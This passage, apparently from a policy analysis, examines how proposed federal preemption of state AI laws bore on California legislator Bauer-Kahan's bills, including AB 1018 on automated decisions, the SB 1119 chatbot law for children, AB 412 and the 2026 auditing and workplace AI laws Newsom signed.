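The concern about startups is reasonable. Trahan's office raises it about AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries, which applies to startups and open-source developers as well as the largest companies. But California could exempt small developers itself, so the concern is a much better argument for amending the law than for barring every state from legislating on the subject.

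Supporters of preemption also cite competition with China. Obernolte said that "China is bent on establishing dominance in this space". Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the 2026 draft, said that America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). McCune thought the country's "standing in the global AI race" depended on Congress acting. None of these statements includes an estimate of how much state laws slow American companies down. The worry is plausible for rules on training and releasing powerful models, but it is hard to see how it applies to a ban on nudification apps.

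### What the May letter conceded

The signatories of the May letter wrote that they "recognize the undesirability" of a patchwork of state laws and supported "targeted, smart regulation of high-risk artificial intelligence systems at the federal level". Jerry McNerney, a state senator who signed it, later told the Sacramento Bee that he understood why state-by-state rules would burden companies, though he compared them to existing differences in emissions and privacy law.

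Both sides say they want federal rules, so much of the dispute is about what should come first. In Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), a group of organizations asked Congress to preempt certain state AI laws temporarily "while a durable national framework is developed". The May signatories wanted states to keep regulating until federal protections existed. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who is open to preemption, took the same position in Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025), saying that state law "can't simply be replaced with nothing".

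If Congress preempts state laws first, it may never pass a federal framework, and people would go without protection until it did. If states legislate first, companies may have to comply with a patchwork of state laws indefinitely. The first risk seems worse, at least for the harms Bauer-Kahan lists, because a company can recover from compliance costs more easily than a child can recover from sexual exploitation.

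The two sides also disagree about whether a federal law should be a floor or a ceiling. The May signatories were vague, writing that states could continue as laboratories "in the meantime", which suggests that state law might eventually give way to a strong federal one. Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group EPIC, was clearer at the December 2026 panel. He wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and courts to displace state rules only where they directly conflict with federal ones.

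A floor would preserve some of the patchwork, though. Schruers wanted one standard that companies could follow in all 50 states, and a floor doesn't guarantee that. Butler's approach would work best if the federal standard were so strong that few states wanted to exceed it.

### The letters of December 2025 and June 2026

In December 2025, twenty Democratic legislators led by Wiener asked California's congressional delegation to oppose federal bills that would override state AI laws. They offered to help write federal legislation through "a partnership that respects state authority".

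Reports disagree about when the lawmakers sent the letter. The Sacramento Bee story carried by GovTech dates it to Thursday, before Trump signed his order, which would be 11 December. KFI AM 640's *California Lawmakers Urge Congress to Protect State AI Laws* dates it to Monday 15 December. The earlier date is more likely because the Bee quoted the letter directly and placed it before the signing, while KFI was summarizing other outlets' coverage.

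It is unclear whether Bauer-Kahan signed the letter. The Bee quoted her statement separately and did not connect her with it. KFI named only Wiener and Senator Steve Padilla, and mentioned Bay Area Assembly members without naming them. She represents a Bay Area district, so she could have been one of them, but that is weak evidence.

Bauer-Kahan signed the 16 June 2026 letter to Congress opposing the Great American AI Act draft, and she is the only Californian listed (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The 203 signatories came from 42 states and included 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent (Office of Senator Michael Moore, *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, 2026). Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the effort with Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican. The range of signatories makes it hard to dismiss the opposition as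 a Californian or Democratic cause.

The signatories claimed that the draft would override state laws on AI development "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections". Read literally, this is false. According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the draft would require large developers to publish their risk frameworks, hire federally licensed auditors, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury. State attorneys general could sue to enforce the transparency rules.

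But these duties replace only some of the state laws that the draft would preempt:

| State law | What the draft offers instead |
|---|---|
| Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois | Binding federal rules on disclosure, incident reports and audits for large developers |
| California's AB 2013, on training-data summaries | Reports on new frontier models, with no required summary of training data |
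| The preempted part of California's SB 942, on watermarking | Voluntary federal standards |

The signatories would have been right to say that the draft removes more than it replaces. Its main safety duties concern catastrophic risks from a few large companies, while its preemption clause covers state laws on the development of any AI model. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights objected at a press conference that the draft neglected civil rights, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption*. Trahan's office replies that general laws on civil rights, copyright, child sexual abuse material and privacy would survive. A lender that discriminated using AI would still be liable, but a state might not be able to make the developer test for bias before releasing the model.

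The signatories also warned that the industry would "weaponize" the clause in court against laws it was not meant to reach. Bullock's analysis gives them some support. He expects courts to judge a state law by its practical effect, as the Supreme Court did when it struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses. Courts might then strike down some child-safety laws for chatbots if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. DLA Piper, however, had concluded that companion chatbot laws would be unaffected.

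Bullock thinks the draft contains the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but that its preemption would make the draft harmful on balance. He would accept a straight exchange of state catastrophic-risk laws for federal ones. The FRONTIER Act, introduced five weeks after the June letter, comes much closer to that exchange.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah who also signed the letter, favored a similar division at the December 2026 panel. He wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and states to keep their authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. That would leave most of the harms on Bauer-Kahan's list to the states. She appears to have made no separate public statement on either federal bill in 2026, so it is unclear whether she would accept this division.

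## How the federal threats bore on her bills

When Bauer-Kahan wrote to Congress in May 2025, she had several AI bills before the California Legislature, and the moratorium would have made most of them unenforceable. That does not show that the federal threats changed what happened to the bills. The most exposed bill, AB 1018 on automated decisions, died in August 2026 after three years of attempts, and almost all the recorded reasons for its troubles arose at the state level.

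### What AB 1018 would have required

AB 1018 covered software that issues a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgment in a "consequential decision", such as whom to hire or admit to a school. The definition in CalMatters' *AB 1018*, a record of the bill's versions, excludes spam filters, calculators and spreadsheets. It would cover a program that ranks rental applicants but not a landlord's spreadsheet of their names.

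The bill placed duties on developers, who make these systems, and on deployers, who use them on people. The 2025 version required developers to evaluate each system's expected accuracy. They also had to record whether they intended any disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a trait such as race) and what they had done about the risk of unanticipated disparate impact (worse results for one group from a seemingly neutral system). From 2030, an independent auditor would have checked that they had done this properly.

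A deployer had to tell people it was using such a system, explain the decision afterwards, and let them correct wrong information and appeal. Three state authorities could sue for up to $25,000 per violation.

### Which federal texts would have reached it

The moratorium explicitly included automated decision systems, so it would have applied to almost all of AB 1018. General civil rights laws would have stayed in force, but California could not have enforced the bill's duties to test, notify and hear appeals, which exist because a rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved.

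The deployers' duties were due to start in January 2027. If Congress had enacted a ten-year moratorium in the summer of 2025, it would have blocked them until 2035. The Senate's five-year version would have ended in 2030, the year the audits were to begin, and California could have avoided it by turning down the broadband money.

The December 2025 executive order was a less direct threat because the attorney general cannot sue over a bill and the Commerce Department's list covers only existing laws. But the order singled out Colorado's AI Act, and EPIC's *Strong Bill Protecting Consumers from Harms of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) had described AB 1018 as similar to that act. If Newsom had signed the 2025 version, it would have been an obvious target. The Justice Department could have challenged California's evaluations with much the same disparate-impact argument it later used in Colorado.

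The order's grant conditions could have affected AB 1018 even before it passed, since a legislator could reasonably have worried that voting for it would cost the state money.

The Great American AI Act draft would have affected AB 1018's duties for deployers and developers differently. The deployers' duties concern use, which the draft left to the states. The developers' duties are harder to classify, because the draft covered the development of AI models, while AB 1018 regulated decision systems. Some decision systems are products built on someone else's model, and others are little more than statistics. A company that adapts a general language model to rank job applicants might be developing a model, or only using one. Requiring developers to evaluate their systems for bias looks more like regulating development than requiring them to give customers instructions does.

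By the end of August 2026 this mattered much less, since Bauer-Kahan had removed the evaluations and audits. The FRONTIER Act, which replaced the draft in July, would not have preempted AB 1018, because its preemption clause covers only catastrophic risk.

### How AB 1018 failed

The Assembly passed AB 1018 by 50 votes to 16 on 2 June 2025, eleven days after the House of Representatives passed the moratorium. The moratorium was the most sweeping federal threat of the period, but it evidently did not deter the Assembly. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee then approved the bill 11–2 in July, and the Appropriations Committee approved it 5–2 in late August. Axios reported in June 2025 that states across the country were also advancing AI safeguards while Congress debated the moratorium.

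In September 2025, in the final hours of the session, Bauer-Kahan held the bill over until 2026. Her office's *1018 Legislative Update* gave two reasons: more engagement with stakeholders and "productive conversations with the Governor's office". She said the pause was "not a retreat". LAist reported that the bill had more than 70 opponents.

The timing also makes preemption a poor explanation for the delay. The US Senate had removed the moratorium in July, and the draft executive order did not leak until November. Bauer-Kahan's earlier versions, AB 331 in 2023 and AB 2930 in 2024, had also failed before anyone in Congress proposed the moratorium.

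The bill returned in August 2026 in a much weaker form. OCBC's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), a notice from the Orange County Business Council, lists most of the changes:

| | 2025 version | August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by developers | Evaluation of accuracy and bias | None |
| Outside audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| What developers give deployers | Summary of the evaluation | Instructions and technical information |
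| Explanation, correction and appeal | After any covered decision | Generally only after an adverse outcome |
| Deadline for certain notices | 5 days | 30 days |
| Who could be sued | Developers, deployers and auditors | Developers and deployers |

The amendments also removed several uses in education and made allowances for companies under federal health and financial privacy rules. Those allowances are the clearest sign of federal law's influence on the text, but they concern long-standing rules and are unrelated to the campaign to preempt state AI laws.

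Most of the larger changes addressed demands that business groups had made a year earlier. In a letter titled *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025), the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies asked legislators to delete the third-party audits, narrow the range of decisions covered and drop the individual notices. They argued that there were hardly any AI auditors, so a legal mandate would let those auditors charge inflated fees. They also warned that staffing agencies would be unable to provide the notices, because their software may search thousands of résumés from people who never applied for the job.

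The staffing example is a good objection to the 2025 wording but a weaker one to the final version, at least for the explanations required after a decision. However, someone the software passes over could still claim an adverse outcome.

The concessions did not win over the opponents. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2026) urged a no vote because the bill still covered tools that merely assist a human decision, kept the notices and appeals, and gave businesses no 60-day period to fix a violation before facing penalties. OCBC called the amendments "meaningful improvements" but remained opposed.

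The last version of AB 1018 is dated 28 August. Two days later the Senate gave the bill its second reading and moved it to third reading, when senators vote on final passage, but they never voted on it. The California Assembly's *Assembly Daily Summary* (2026), which lists each action on Assembly bills from 31 August to 1 September, has no entry for AB 1018. It shows the Senate passing another of Bauer-Kahan's bills, AB 2047 on technology to stop 3D printers from making guns, by 29 votes to 10.

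The two-year session ended that night, so AB 1018 died without reaching the governor, and anyone who wants to revive it will have to introduce a new bill. The legislative records contain no explanation of why senators did not vote on it. Continued business opposition is the most likely reason, but this is an inference.

### Whether opponents used preemption against it

The chamber's 2025 letter has a section on preemption, but the signatories wanted California to preempt its own cities and counties, not Congress to preempt the states. They asked legislators to imagine even a quarter of the state's 482 municipalities adopting different rules for impact assessments. This is the patchwork argument applied to local rules, and it would have been awkward for Bauer-Kahan to reject it outright while her allies were conceding that a patchwork of state laws was undesirable.

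The letter alludes to the federal question only once, in a remark that such decisions belong "if not at the federal level, at a state one". It does not mention the moratorium, which had failed six weeks earlier. The signatories included the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose president later argued in Washington for a single national standard. Some of the same groups were therefore opposing state AI rules in both Sacramento and Washington, but they did not use the federal campaign as an argument in this letter.

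OCBC's notice contains the clearest federal argument. Near the end, after complaints about compliance and lawsuits, it says AB 1018 raised questions about how California's rules would interact with "evolving federal requirements" and other states' laws, and that a patchwork could raise costs. OCBC did not say that federal law would override the bill or that California should wait for Congress.

Federal pressure may more plausibly have affected AB 1018 indirectly, through Colorado. By August, three months after Colorado replaced the law that xAI and the Justice Department were challenging, the chamber was telling California senators that Colorado's experience was "a warning, not a roadmap". If federal pressure helped cause Colorado's retreat, it also gave AB 1018's opponents one of their better arguments. The amended bill resembled Colorado's replacement, since both relied mainly on telling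 people about automated decisions.

But the chamber blamed the flaws in Colorado's law and did not mention the lawsuit. It also said Colorado had spent years trying to make the law workable, which suggests the state might have retreated even without the lawsuit.

No public evidence shows that a federal threat delayed AB 1018, shaped its amendments or stopped the final vote. Federal risk may have come up in Bauer-Kahan's talks with the governor's office, which were private. The duties she gave up were also the ones most exposed to the Great American AI Act draft. This fits equally well with her trying to protect the bill from Congress or giving business groups what they had asked for in 2025, but documents support only the second explanation.

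### Companion chatbots: a veto, then a law

AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act, would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual conversation. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. He said he supported its aim but feared that such broad restrictions could lead to a total ban on these products for minors.

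That fear was reasonable, because a language model can produce almost anything given the right prompt, and a careful lawyer might have advised a company to bar children altogether. Supporters could reply that this was an acceptable result for a product that could not meet the standard. The dispute was about how strict the rule should be, and the recorded reasons for the veto do not include preemption.

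Bauer-Kahan then co-authored a successor, SB 1119, called "Adam's Law", which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. It regulates how companies run chatbots for children instead of applying a test of whether a chatbot could ever cause harm. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes it as the only American law that requires companion chatbot operators both to carry out a comprehensive risk assessment for child users and to undergo independent child safety audits. Operators must also verify ages and set default limits on how long a child can chat.

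Under SB 1119, a child who suffers actual harm from a violation, or a parent acting for that child, can sue. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), state agencies or the attorney general enforce all the other bills in its survey. The law is therefore demanding, even though it avoids the rule that Newsom rejected.

The House moratorium would have stopped California from enforcing either bill. The executive order's child-safety exception would not stop the task force from suing over SB 1119, but such a suit would be politically awkward because the administration had told Congress to spare that kind of law.

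The Great American AI Act draft would probably have left most of SB 1119 in place. An operator can check a user's age or end a long session without altering the underlying model. The duty to reduce risks to children is more vulnerable to preemption, since an operator might be able to meet it only by retraining the model. Bullock had this worry about chatbot laws in general. The FRONTIER Act largely removes the problem by protecting state laws on harms to minors.

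### Training data and the Stanford hearing

AB 412 would have required developers of generative AI to document the copyrighted works they knew they had used in training, and to answer rights holders who asked about their own work. The bill plainly would have regulated AI development. The moratorium would have blocked it. The Great American AI Act draft probably would have too, since it would have preempted AB 2013, the milder training-data law already in force. If AB 412 had been enacted, the Commerce Department could have examined it under the executive order as a law that compels disclosure.

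AB 412's most serious federal problem was copyright law, which Pamela Samuelson had raised at the Stanford hearing in December 2025. The 1976 Copyright Act expressly preempts state rights equivalent to copyright. Whether that covers AB 412 is debatable, because a right to be told about a use differs from a right to forbid it or be paid for it. But a court could decide the question without any new law from Congress, so the defeat of every preemption proposal since 2025 would not help the bill.

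Preemption did come up in the debate over AB 412, but as ordinary copyright preemption. The newer threats do not seem to have softened the legislators' position. They held the hearing in the same month as the executive order and said there that they would not wait for Washington. AB 412 received no action on the last day of the 2026 session and appears to have died in the Senate. Nothing in the available record connects that outcome with the order or the federal draft.

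### The auditing bills

Bauer-Kahan had more success with AB 1405, which she paired with Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813. In June, Webster (2026) reported in *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills* that the two legislators presented the bills as safety standards for independent assessments of AI. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors, while SB 813 directs a state agency to qualify and regulate "independent verification organizations", which would assess the risks of large AI models. The California Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session’s final hours* describes the resulting review system as voluntary.

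Both became law. WilmerHale counts California as the third state with such a framework, after Connecticut and Virginia.

Of her recent work, the auditor registry bill is closest to the subject of the FRONTIER Act, whose preemption clause covers outside audits for catastrophic risk. The bill's voluntary design probably protects it, because the registry regulates auditors and places no substantive obligation on developers, who may decline a review. If California later made the reviews compulsory, it would conflict with the federal clause.

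There is no evidence that the sponsors chose a voluntary system for this reason. The Legislature passed the bills five weeks after Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, so the federal bill did not deter it from passing them. The laws may make audits more practical in any future version of AB 1018, since a register of auditors would partly answer the chamber's complaint that there were hardly any to hire.

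### What Newsom signed in 2026

Governor Newsom's decisions are the best test of whether the federal threats discouraged California from regulating AI. On 30 September, his deadline, he signed SB 947, McNerney's No Robo Bosses Act, which forbids employers to rely solely on an automated decision system to fire or discipline a worker. If the system's output is the primary basis for the decision, a human must corroborate it. Newsom had vetoed a different version in 2025.

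The governor vetoed bills on automated firing and children's chatbots before the executive order, then signed successors to both after it. One would expect the reverse if the order had frightened him. The comparison is imperfect because legislators had rewritten both bills, and because SB 947 regulates the use of AI, which the federal bills of 2026 mostly leave to the states.

Newsom's approval of a health care bill is harder to reconcile with the view that the order worked. According to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), he also signed a requirement that developers of clinical decision tools take reasonable steps to reduce known or predictable bias. The requirement resembles the developer duties that Bauer-Kahan had cut from AB 1018, and the administration had attacked Colorado over a similar idea. Since Newsom was willing to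 sign a bias rule for one industry, the federal campaign against such rules can't easily explain the failure of AB 1018, which covered nearly all industries.

Labor politics explains more than the federal threats do. Johnson (2026) reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that union leaders had pressed for nine AI bills and said the outcome would affect their support for any presidential run by Newsom. They won seven, and Newsom vetoed the other two, which would have protected health care workers. The laws he signed the same day restrict workplace surveillance and require employers to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff.

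Federal hostility may even have made signing more appealing to Newsom. *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (Maxwell, 2026) noted that he signed the act one day after President Trump hosted AI executives at the White House. Newsom's announcement said that "super intelligence is clearly not coming from the White House", and he signed a mocking order declaring that California would go on calling the technology "artificial intelligence". Defying Trump on AI had obvious attractions for a Democrat expected to run for president. This is some evidence that the conflict influenced him, though the unions' demands would have given him a strong reason to sign without it.
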